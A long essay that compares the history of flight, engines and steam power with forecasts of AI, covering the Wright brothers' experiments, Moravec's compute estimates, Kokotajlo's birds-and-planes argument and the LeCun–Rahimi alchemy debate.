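Wilbur described their first test in a letter of 6 October to Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised and encouraged them (Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). They laid a bicycle wheel on its side so that it could turn freely, and attached a curved surface and a smaller flat plate that faced the wind. Then they mounted the wheel on the front of a bicycle and rode at 12 to 15 miles per hour. The two surfaces should have balanced with the curved one at 5 degrees, according to Lilienthal's table, but it had to be set at 18 degrees.

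The same letter explains where 0.0033 came from. Greydanus credits the Wrights with discovering from wind tunnel experiments that the accepted value was about 60 per cent too high. The excess was closer to 50 per cent, and Wilbur found the better number largely by looking it up. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had published values about two-thirds of the accepted one, and the US Weather Bureau and another experimenter, Dines, had found much the same. Several other published values were wrong, and Wilbur worked out which to believe by checking them against what his gliders had done.

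He and Orville needed new measurements to find c. Ten days later, he described the instrument in another letter (Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). A fan blew air through a long box with a glass cover. Inside, the lift on a small model wing pulled against the pressure on a flat plate that faced the wind, and the angle at which the instrument's arms came to rest gave the wing's lift as a fraction of the plate's pressure. Both surfaces stood in the same stream of air, so the result did not depend on the air's speed, k or the faulty wind gauge. On 6 October Wilbur had been "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was very seriously in error, but after the first readings, on the 16th, he thought Lilienthal "very much nearer the truth" than he had supposed.

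The Wright brothers described making preliminary measurements on "a great number" of wing shapes, then systematic ones on nearly 50. They tested these at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees, which comes to roughly 900 readings. They chose the shapes to show what caused the differences in the readings, such as how deeply a wing is curved, where it is thickest and how its edge is finished. Popular accounts often say that they tested 200 wings, and Greydanus says hundreds.

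The Wright brothers measured more pressure on a square flat plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45. Everybody before them had found the reverse, so they doubted their instruments and tested the result with a weathervane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the result was right, the vane should be unstable when it pointed straight into the wind, because any swing would increase the pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and turn the vane further. The vane settled with one plate at about 30 degrees and the other at about 50, as they had predicted.

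Historians of engineering call the brothers' method parameter variation, which means testing a device systematically, changing one feature at a time. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) discusses a later case at length, the propeller tests that W. F. Durand and E. P. Lesley ran from 1916 to 1926. No theory was good enough for choosing a propeller, so Durand and Lesley measured how propellers of different proportions performed, and designers could then choose from the results. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* treats theories and wind tunnels as two tools for the same job, one used on paper and the other by experiment. By that standard the Wrights knew a great deal about wings in 1902, because they could say how much a given wing would lift, although they couldn't have derived it from the laws of motion.

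### What the buzzards contributed

In 1901, Wilbur thought that wings and engines were already good enough, at least in outline, and that the main obstacle was balancing and steering. Birds had helped him with this problem. In May 1900, before the first glider, he wrote to Octave Chanute that buzzards tipped over by a gust seemed to right themselves by twisting one wingtip up and the other down, so that the bird became "an animated windmill" (Wright (1900), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He proposed that the pilot do the same by twisting the whole wing structure, which would give one side a steeper angle to the wind and therefore more lift. Engineers call this wing warping. Wilbur explained the mechanism with a square cardboard tube, which twists when its top slides forward at one end and back at the other but otherwise stays stiff.

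He also used birds as an existence proof. The buzzard's soaring convinced him that skill mattered more than engines. He admitted that nobody knew what kept a soaring bird up, though he was almost sure it was rising air, and he argued that whatever held up the bird could hold up a machine just as well. This was a fair inference, and he made it while understanding very little about how birds fly.

Chanute later disputed that wing warping was the brothers' discovery, since others had proposed and tried it, though he always gave them immense credit for making it work (Chanute, in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). When the brothers warped the wings in free flight, the side that should have risen sometimes sank, because its steeper angle also increased its drag and slowed it. A fixed vertical vane at the back made the glider "absolutely dangerous". The brothers solved the problem by adding a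 part no buzzard has, a movable vertical rudder that turned together with the warping of the wings.

J. S. Harris argues in Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* that early designers failed to see that aeroplanes need a vertical tail because birds don't have one. He also thinks they were late to adopt flat-bottomed wings because they had accepted the bird's wing without question. Until late in the First World War, most aircraft had thin wings, hollowed underneath like a bird's. These left no room for a strong internal beam, so struts and wires had to hold them up, whereas a flat-bottomed wing could be deep enough to support itself. Copying seems to have helped most when designers knew why a feature worked and so could tell when to drop it.

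### Propellers on paper, and four flights

In September and October 1902 the Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides with a new machine designed from their own tables. Orville wrote that they then felt ready to calculate a machine's performance in advance, more accurately than any of their predecessors could.

The Wright brothers expected propellers to be the easy part, because they planned to borrow the theory from marine engineers. But marine engineers had only rules of thumb, and after a century of use the exact action of a ship's propeller was "still very obscure". The ship's propeller is thus a good example of a machine that people built and sold long before they understood it. The brothers were not in a position to run a long series of trials, so they had to work out a theory themselves. They treated the propeller as a wing travelling along a spiral and argued about it for months, sometimes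 persuading each other so thoroughly that they swapped sides and still disagreed. Their first propellers, built entirely from calculation, turned 66 per cent of the power supplied into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had managed.

They checked other numbers too. Chanute warned them that machinery usually lost about 20 per cent of its power in transmission, but they had allowed only 5 per cent for their chain drive. To test this, they hung a chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on both sides and measured how much extra sand it took to make one side lift the other. The loss was 5 per cent, matching their allowance.

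On 17 December 1903, the brothers flew four times with a home-made engine of about 12 horsepower. The first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground against a wind of about 20 miles per hour. The machine carried a stopwatch, a wind gauge and a counter for the propellers' revolutions, which all started and stopped together, so the brothers could check their propeller calculations.

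### The theory that came afterwards

The Wrights still had no general theory of why a wing produces lift. The theory engineers later adopted treats the air passing a wing as a steady stream combined with air circling the wing, which speeds up the flow above and slows it below. The lift per foot of wing equals the air's density times the wing's airspeed times the strength of this circulation. Martin Wilhelm Kutta published an early version in Germany in 1902, while the Wrights were designing and flying their third glider, and Nikolai Joukowski proved the general formula in Russia in 1906. Ludwig Prandtl's theory of wings of limited length, which explained why a long narrow wing works better than a short broad one, appeared at the end of the First World War. Greydanus dates the mathematical theory of flight to the 1920s and 1930s, which is late for its origin but about right for its use in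 American design.

People who know this history still disagree about how much the brothers understood. Truth in Aviation History's *The WRight Perspective* (2018), a blog post by a critic of the Wrights, quotes the claim that by the end of 1903 the brothers had all the fundamental understanding they needed. It objects that they didn't know how curved wings lift or how to control the direction of flight. The post appears to be responding to Culick and Jex's *Aerodynamics, stability, and control of the 1903 Wright Flyer* (1987).

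The objection about lift is true, but it doesn't address what the Wrights needed to know. To build the 1903 machine, they had to know how much their wings would lift, and they did. The objection about control is overstated, since they had already steered gliders successfully, but it is partly right. The 1903 machine pitched up and down badly because the front rudder was hinged too near its centre. In 1904 the brothers found that the aeroplane sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully fix this until September 1905. So their understanding of the aeroplane remained incomplete for almost two years after the first flight.

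### Calculation or experiment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, made the Wrights a point of dispute among writers on the subject. His essay "Failure By Analogy" (2008) attacks people who expect a machine to be intelligent because it resembles a brain. He compares them to an alchemist who puts yellow glaze on lead and hopes for gold. Neural networks of the usual kind, he wrote, resemble biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. The Wrights are his example of better reasoning. He says they looked at birds but calculated that their plane would fly before they flew it, and he is fairly confident that birds did not appear in the final calculations.

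The AI researcher Quintin Pope published a long critique of Yudkowsky in 2023, and the essay came up in the comments. One commenter said that wing warping, the brothers' central innovation, was "literally directly copied from birds" and involved almost no aerodynamic calculation. According to this commenter, the brothers collected existing designs from the Smithsonian, tested them quickly in a wind tunnel and built the best few, a process "light on formal theory and heavy on experimentation". Another commenter welcomed the correction but pointed out that it is compatible with what Yudkowsky had said, since the brothers' confidence could still have come from their tests rather than from their design's likeness to a bird.

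Yudkowsky is right about the calculations, since neither the lift formula nor the propeller theory has a term for resemblance to a bird. But the Wrights had used the same lift formula to calculate that their 1901 glider would carry a man, and they were wrong by a factor of three. By 1903 they had better numbers to put into the formula, from the wind tunnel and from gliding. Anyone who cites the Wrights to show the value of calculating first should also mention that they spent two years finding out that they couldn't yet calculate reliably.

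The commenter is right that the Wright brothers relied mostly on experiment, and right about where Wilbur said he got the idea of twisting the wings. The rest of the account is less accurate. The Smithsonian supplied reading matter, and the brothers used their wind tunnel to test small surfaces that they had deliberately varied to learn what each feature did. They did not try out other people's aircraft until one worked. The account also leaves out the propellers, which the brothers designed from theory because they lacked the means to experiment.

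A third commenter offered the Montgolfier brothers, French balloonists of the 1780s, who built a working hot-air balloon in the belief that smoke made it rise. They are a much better example than the Wrights of people succeeding with a wrong theory. But their mistake did little harm, because a fire that makes smoke also makes hot air. The Wrights, by contrast, lost a season to a wrong value of k. How far an AI developer can get with a mistaken theory of intelligence may depend on the kind of mistake, and neither example shows which kind to expect.

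The Wrights also came up in an exchange about how to develop a dangerous technology safely. One writer said that they had worked by trial and error and could not have solved the problem of control without building and testing an aeroplane. Another replied that this was technically true but misleading. Testing an aeroplane that nobody can control may kill the pilot, he or she argued, so the brothers had to learn most of what they needed from kites, bird-watching, the wind tunnel and tests of separate parts. The second writer also asked what the equivalent of a wind tunnel would be for AI. The Wrights' papers mostly support the second writer. Lilienthal, who died in a gliding accident in 1896, had flown for only about five hours in five years, and Wilbur first planned to practise by the hour on a rope hung from a tower, with a counterweight to break his fall. When the wind was too weak to lift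 a man, he and Orville flew the glider empty and worked the controls from the ground. But Wilbur also wrote that anyone who wanted perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. The fault in turning appeared only in powered flight, and in 1905 it caused a wing to hit a thorn tree with the pilot on board.

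## Engine power and computing power

The Wrights couldn't have flown under power in 1803, however much they had known about wings, because the engines of that time were far too heavy for the power they produced. Some writers on AI think better engines mattered more than anything the brothers learned from their wind tunnel. They argue that aeroplanes arrived when engines reached a sufficient power-to-weight ratio, and that machine intelligence will arrive when researchers have enough computation. Anyone who accepts this can try to forecast AI by estimating how much computation a brain performs and tracking the price of computers.

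### A shingle with an engine

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument as a doctoral student at Stanford. He first wrote the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) in 1976 to explain why AI was progressing so slowly. Programs could already do algebra and calculus better than most people with training, but they did worst at what people find easiest, such as seeing and hearing. He blamed the computers, which he thought were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for such tasks.

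His own program steered a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera and needed several minutes to process each picture. He often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, to find out whether a change had helped, and many promising changes would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower. He thought his colleagues had stopped mentioning the shortage of computing power partly because they feared for their funding.

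Moravec compared AI researchers to early aircraft designers. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but without a good power-to-weight ratio it was "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle (a flat wooden roof tile) will fly. Designers could best refine the theory of lift after some experience with mediocre aeroplanes. AI researchers lacked the computing power for crude methods, so they spent years looking for efficient ones that might not exist. He likened this to designing the best possible aeroplane from first principles, which he considered honourable but slow.

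The history of flight only partly fits this order of events. The general theory of lift came into use after the first flights, but the Wrights measured wings and learned to steer gliders before they had an engine. A powerful engine will get even a shingle off the ground, but it won't make the shingle safe to ride.

### Counting the eye's operations

Moravec also tried to calculate how much computing power AI needed, beginning with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points, or pixels. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations on the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one such operation, so he supposed that seeing takes a thousand operations in succession. The eye handles about ten pictures a second:

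1,000 operations × 10 pictures a second = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second

The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for just one of these:

10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000

By this estimate the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced the requirement to about 100,000 PDP-10s, reasoning that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

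His second estimate covered the whole brain and used a formula from information theory:

computing power = log₂N ÷ t

N is the number of states that the machine could enter next, all equally likely, and t is the time it takes to enter one. In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes log₂N equal to 27 and the computing power 27 million bits a second. He lowered this to 8.5 million, mainly because different instructions can lead to the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which can fire or stay silent every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He called this about a million times the power of a PDP-10, although 40 trillion divided by 8.5 million is nearly five million.

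This formula measures how many different things a machine might do next, useful or not. Forty billion coins tossed a thousand times a second would score as highly as the brain. The estimate for vision is more informative because it compares the eye and the computer on roughly the same job, but it assumes that the cortex works as intensively as the few layers of cells that scientists had studied in detail.

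### Seeing one picture slowly

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, responded to an earlier draft of the essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec asked for.

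Moravec's draft claimed that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning methods that would work if computers were fast enough. McCarthy called this "simply false". Moravec kept the claim in the 1978 version but added that such solutions were impractical on the machines of the time.

McCarthy also proposed a test. If seeing takes a thousand operations and the PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, the machine should process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, should need only about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. So if researchers lacked only speed, they could already have shown a computer understanding a single picture, very slowly.

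This is a good objection. An aeroplane with a tenth of the power it needs can't take off, but a computer with a tenth of the speed it needs can still finish the calculation in ten times as long, provided it has enough memory. Nobody ran the 44-hour demonstration because nobody knew which thousand operations to use.

Moravec's best reply is that researchers need computing power to find the operations in the first place. He wrote that faster machines would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. Machine vision advanced in much this way. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using operations it had learned from about 1.2 million photographs. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A PDP-10, which did about a million operations a second, would have needed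 some 15,000 years to do them. McCarthy was right that researchers in 1976 didn't know how to make a computer see, but they could hardly have found this method on the machines they had.

One of today's specialised AI chips does about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, roughly a billion times as many as a PDP-10. This computing power and the ideas of 1976 didn't produce human-level intelligence on their own, since today's systems rely on training methods and network designs that researchers developed or refined later. Nobody has come close to demonstrating McCarthy's other claim, that a well-programmed computer of 1976 could be as intelligent as a person.

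### The forecast for 1988 and the long stall

Moravec expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. He estimated that $1,000 already bought the parts for a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars would therefore buy the parts for a thousand such machines in 1978 and the equivalent of a million in about 1988, which he thought would make a machine equal to a human feasible.

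Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supplied figures for checking this forecast. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and rated the PDP-10 at just under 1 MIPS. In 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer, so a million dollars bought about a thousand PDP-10s' worth of computation, roughly a thousandth of what he had forecast. He had thought a million dollars already bought that much in 1978. Since prices fell a great deal between 1978 and 1990, his starting price was probably far too low.

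In 1998 he also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. By then, robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, which is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, roughly a hundred times his 1978 estimate. At the 1990 price, that much would have cost $100 billion.

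Moravec checked his new estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, and took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one-three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

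Moravec's account of AI's slow years is more convincing. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he pointed out that AI researchers used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s but only about $10,000 in the late 1980s. As computers became cheaper, research groups multiplied and each program ran on a cheaper machine. The power available to a typical AI program therefore stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent its programmers their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily. After 1990, AI researchers' machines became faster, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across country. The timing suggests that slow computers had held the field back, although researchers also improved their methods then.

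Moravec now predicted that 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, would reach home computers before 2030. This forecast has proved much more accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 at about $2,000, does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, though these aren't quite equivalent to a general-purpose computer's instructions. He also predicted that large computers "at the factory" would do the training and that companies would copy the results into smaller machines, which is roughly how they distribute AI models today. But the card has not brought the humanlike robot he expected from such hardware.

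### Engines and bird muscle

In January 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, returned to the comparison with new data in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He stages a debate about when people will build transformative AI, usually defined as AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. "Shorty" expects it soon and "Longs" doesn't. He sets their debate beside an imaginary one about flying machines in the late 1800s.

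The nineteenth-century Shorty says that the key variables are an engine's power and weight. Once engines match bird muscle, he expects a flying machine within a few years. Longs replies that birds flap, that they may respond to tiny eddies between their feathers, and that nobody knows how they soar or steer. The modern Shorty likewise thinks the key variables are the size of a neural network and how long it trains. Once engineers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, he expects human-level AI within a few years. The modern Longs replies that brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, that cells other than neurons may matter, and that people learn from far less data.

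To check the claim about engines, Kokotajlo had a research assistant collect the power and weight of historical engines and plot their ratios by date, alongside the ratio for bird muscle. Engines matched bird muscle at about the time people first flew aeroplanes, as Kokotajlo had guessed before he saw the data. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. He calls this only weak evidence about AI and would like to see a study of more inventions with a counterpart in nature.

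He notes that he and his assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, that the weights of many steam engines include the rest of the locomotive, and that the bar comes from a single species of bird. He doubts that any of this changes the overall picture.

A more serious problem is that matching bird muscle is neither necessary nor sufficient for flight. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle gives about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle. Yet in August 1977 a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Condor*, designed by the American engineer Paul MacCready, around a figure-of-eight course. MacCready made up for the low power with an aircraft that weighed about 70 pounds and had a 96-foot wingspan. Samuel Langley's full-sized aircraft of 1903 had an engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' engine at a broadly similar weight, but the aircraft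 fell into the Potomac River twice in the last three months of the year. Wilbur Wright had long considered engines a lesser problem than steering.

Kokotajlo's more careful claim is consistent with these cases. He says that extra power makes it easier to find a design that works, but won't fix a particular design that doesn't. (Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger.) As an example, he described a simple craft that people could have built with much better engines. It was U-shaped, with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it stable. A commenter pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, because the rotors tilt with it and keep pushing in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the mistake. Like Langley's real aircraft, his imaginary one had more than enough power but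 lacked a sound design.

### Why the brain would look complicated anyway

The graph is only a supporting part of the essay. Kokotajlo mainly disputes a common argument that transformative AI must be far away because the brain has some important and mysterious property that evolution took a long time to produce and engineers can't reproduce.

Suppose that engineers could in fact build such an AI with a simple network ten times the size of a brain. He argues that the human brain would still look just as it does, and gives several reasons:

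- Evolved things are generally hard for people to understand, even where a simple design would serve. People still lacked a full theory of flapping flight long after they had aeroplanes.
- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, so evolution had good reason to find clever ways of saving space.
- A childhood ten times longer would give more time to learn but also more chances to be eaten, so it was better to build in some behaviour as instinct.
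- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it gets elaborate improvements almost free.
- An animal with a capable but blank brain might not care about reproducing, and much of the brain's complexity may exist to make sure that it does.

The reasoning is sound. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. If the brain would be complicated whether or not a simple design could work, its complexity is almost no evidence either way. The argument removes one reason for thinking AI is hard, but it doesn't show that a simple design exists.

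Kokotajlo also points out that aeroplanes work well although they use energy less efficiently than birds, citing measurements by AI Impacts, a research group that studies historical precedents for AI. Inefficiency matters less for an aeroplane because people can buy fuel for it, while a bird has to find its own food.

Moravec compared the energy efficiency of brains and computers with the physical limit, which is set by the minimum energy needed for each bit of information a device produces. He calculated that a brain running on 40 watts is about a hundred-millionth as efficient as the limit allows, and that the PDP-10, which used 10 kilowatts, was billions of times less efficient than the brain. Most of the computer's waste came from how engineers had organised it. A standard electronic switch of the time was about a hundred times less efficient than a neuron, and the newest kind was about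 equal to one. By his estimate, engineers had already matched the efficiency of the brain's components in the 1970s, but did not know how to arrange such components into a mind.

### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo says that an argument from the brain can work only if it shows that transformative AI needs the property in question and that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon after they have large enough networks. He tries this with data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples.

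The weak version of the argument is that transformative AI is far off because people learn from much less data than AI systems do, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled. Kokotajlo answers that aeroplanes fly even though a bird as wasteful with energy would soon die.

In the stronger version, which draws on the work of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, transformative AI has to do things like run companies, lead armies and design new chips. Running a company produces far fewer training examples than driving a lorry or answering phones in a call centre. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed. Larger networks do learn from less data, but on that trend they might still need far more than people do, even after several more tenfold increases in computation. Researchers have also spent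 decades looking for better methods.

Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't persuaded by it. He had made up some of its factual claims as plausible examples, and he suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as well that flight needed a bird's energy efficiency or its skill at steering. In his view, energy efficiency wasn't necessary enough, and control wasn't difficult enough, for either argument to hold.

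A commenter later objected to the claim that data efficiency would take decades, citing EfficientZero. The program, published later in 2021, learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and scored higher on average than human testers. The example is a fair reason not to say "decades". But a game gives the player a score and lets him start again. The stronger argument depends on tasks that offer few chances to practise, such as leading a company through a merger, so success at video games doesn't answer it.

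### Fusion, tiny robots and the cost of searching

Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay also asked whether other inventions would support the opposite conclusion. One suggested nuclear fusion. The Sun is a natural example, and the key variables seem to be temperature and pressure. Engineers have long been able to match these, but they still don't have fusion power stations.

Another commenter weakened the example by pointing out that the Sun produces very little power for its volume, so an engineer who copied it perfectly would have a useless power station. He expected temperature and pressure to determine when fusion succeeds, but thought the required values depended on the physics of reactors, not on conditions in the Sun. Similarly, computation may be the key variable for AI even if the amount in a human brain has no special importance.

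He thought that tiny self-replicating robots, comparable to living cells, were a better counterexample. Even if engineers could precisely position every atom in a cubic millimetre, they still wouldn't know where each one should go. He accepted that a stronger engine can make up for a poor wing, but trading computation for thought seemed very different to him. His objection is effective against anyone who uses flight to argue that power can always replace ingenuity. Kokotajlo replied that he had other reasons for believing this about AI, including the better performance of larger networks and the possibility of using computers to search for good designs.

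The commenter doubted that searching would help as much as this suggests. Suppose a laboratory has just enough computation to train one network for a human lifetime. If it tries a billion designs, each gets a billionth of the total. The laboratory is then choosing among very small networks, and it can no longer use the comparison with a human brain to predict the results.

Another commenter observed that flight evolved several times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once, which suggests that intelligence is harder to produce. Moravec had tried to show that intelligence was less exceptional. He described an octopus that spent a long time probing a corked bowl with a lobster inside, then pulled out the cork and ate the lobster. The octopus's brain evolved independently of ours, and so did the parts of the crow's brain used for difficult learning.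 His examples suggest that evolution can produce clever animals by several routes. But neither octopuses nor crows reached human-level intelligence, and the fact that it evolved once is little evidence of how hard that last step was.

### A human lifetime of computation

Kokotajlo deliberately didn't say how much computation his milestone involves. Cotra had made an estimate in her 2020 report on forecasting transformative AI. She took the brain to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn a profession:

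10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

With Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain, the answer would be 10²³. Moravec estimated the speed a machine needs to think as fast as a person, whereas Cotra estimated the total computation needed to train it.

AI companies have since passed both totals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 20 human lifetimes' worth, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 500 lifetimes' worth, to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025.

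Companies reached these totals partly by training their networks on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the networks may still be smaller than a brain. GPT-3, one of the largest networks when Kokotajlo wrote, had 175 billion weights, whereas Moravec estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons.

GPT-4 could write working computer programs, pass difficult professional examinations and discuss almost any subject. But models had improved steadily below 10²⁴ operations and kept improving above it, so nothing special seems to have happened at that point. GPT-4 also couldn't keep learning from its work after training.

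Shorty expected human-level AI within a few years of the milestone. By October 2026, leading figures in the industry disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Few people would have debated whether GPT-3 was AGI. Shorty's forecast has therefore done better than Longs would have expected, but whether it came true depends on what counts as human-level. If a lifetime's computation were enough with any reasonable method, there would surely be no dispute about a model trained with 500 times as much.

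### Calculating the requirement in advance

The biggest difference between the two cases is that an aircraft designer can calculate how much engine power he needs before he builds anything. In level flight, the propellers must push hard enough to overcome drag, so:

engine power = drag × speed ÷ efficiency

Take a machine of about the size of the Wrights', weighing 750 pounds with its pilot, with one pound of drag for every eight pounds of weight. At 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, it needs:

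(750 ÷ 8) × 44 ≈ 4,100 foot-pounds a second ≈ 7.5 horsepower

Because the propellers turn only 66 per cent of the power into useful work and the chain drive loses 5 per cent, the required engine power rises to about 12 horsepower. A designer who knows these figures can tell whether an engine is powerful enough before installing it.

Calculating the power needed for flight requires good figures for lift and drag, which Newton's rule couldn't supply. So for most of the nineteenth century, people couldn't reliably calculate the power required. They could do so only after experimenters had measured enough wings, which was still before anyone flew.

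AI researchers have no comparable formula for general intelligence. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose about a hundredfold in 20 years. Cotra considered several possible requirements besides the computation of a human lifetime. The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which is 17 factors of ten above a lifetime. In the comments on his essay, Kokotajlo called this "not very far, when you think about it", because spreading one's belief evenly over the range would put nearly 6 per cent on each factor of ten. But if the Wrights' estimates had started at 12 horsepower and spanned 17 factors of ten, the highest would have exceeded the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

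Researchers can predict a language model's error in guessing the next piece of text, which falls smoothly as training compute rises. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is an engineering calculation, like working out the thrust of a propeller. But an aircraft designer also knows how much thrust the aircraft needs to take off, while nobody knows how low a model's error must fall to produce AGI, or whether lowering it will be enough.

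## Steam engines before thermodynamics

Many AI researchers are content to work without such a formula for now, and their favourite precedent is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, but physicists had no satisfactory theory of heat engines until about 1850. In December 2017 Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, used this example to argue against a colleague who had compared their field to alchemy.

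### Rahimi's complaint and LeCun's reply

The colleague was Ali Rahimi of Google, who was accepting an award at NIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning. He said that machine learning had become alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the same comparison about AI in 1965. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, Rahimi credited alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, and machine learning with recognising speech and beating people at Go. But alchemists also believed they could make gold, and he didn't want systems built on alchemy to run healthcare or influence elections.

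One of Rahimi's examples was a team whose network's error rate rose from under 25 per cent to nearly 100 after somebody changed how a piece of underlying software rounded numbers. Another was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers and speeds up training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of each layer's inputs to keep changing while earlier layers learn. Rahimi asked whether anybody had shown this. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise that brought the shift back, and their networks still trained about as well, so the method apparently worked for some other reason.

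LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. Engineering artefacts, he wrote, "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and he gave a list:

- The lens and the telescope came before the theory of optics.
- The steam engine came before thermodynamics.
- The aeroplane came before aerodynamics.
- Radio and data communication came before information theory.
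- The computer came before computer science.

His explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't take up a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also thought insisting on theory had already done harm. Neural networks often worked well, but there was no mathematical guarantee that training would settle on an answer, so most researchers abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods that had one. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Blaming the field for its lack of theory, he wrote, was like blaming James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the French engineer who founded the theory of heat engines.

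Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi granted that alchemical methods were important and said he wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems", mainly so that newcomers could learn what the experts knew. LeCun agreed about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, since physicists have no general formula even for three bodies moving under gravity. Yiran Chen of Duke University, whom Synced also quotes, thought the positions were compatible because Rahimi wanted better explanations, while LeCun thought the methods could solve problems without them.

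Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* reports that a few months later Rahimi and several collaborators presented a paper documenting examples of the problem and proposing remedies. *Google AI Expert* reports that they recommended removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. This is a form of parameter variation, much like the method eighteenth-century engineers used to improve the steam engine.

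### The weight of the air

An older form of LeCun's example is the saying that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. Today in Science History attributes it to the biochemist Lawrence Henderson, perhaps in 1917. The historian Eugene Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, thinks the saying is particularly inappropriate because Newcomen's engine depended on a scientific discovery from the previous century, that air has weight and presses on everything.

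Steam hardly pushed the piston in Newcomen's engine. It filled a cylinder at little more than the pressure of the surrounding air, and then a jet of cold water condensed it and left a partial vacuum. The air outside pushed the piston down into the cylinder, which pulled down one end of a large pivoted beam and raised the pump rod at the other. The first engine's piston was 21 inches across, with an area of about 346 square inches, and the vacuum was worth about half an atmosphere, or 7.35 pounds on each square inch:

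346 × 7.35 ≈ 2,500 pounds

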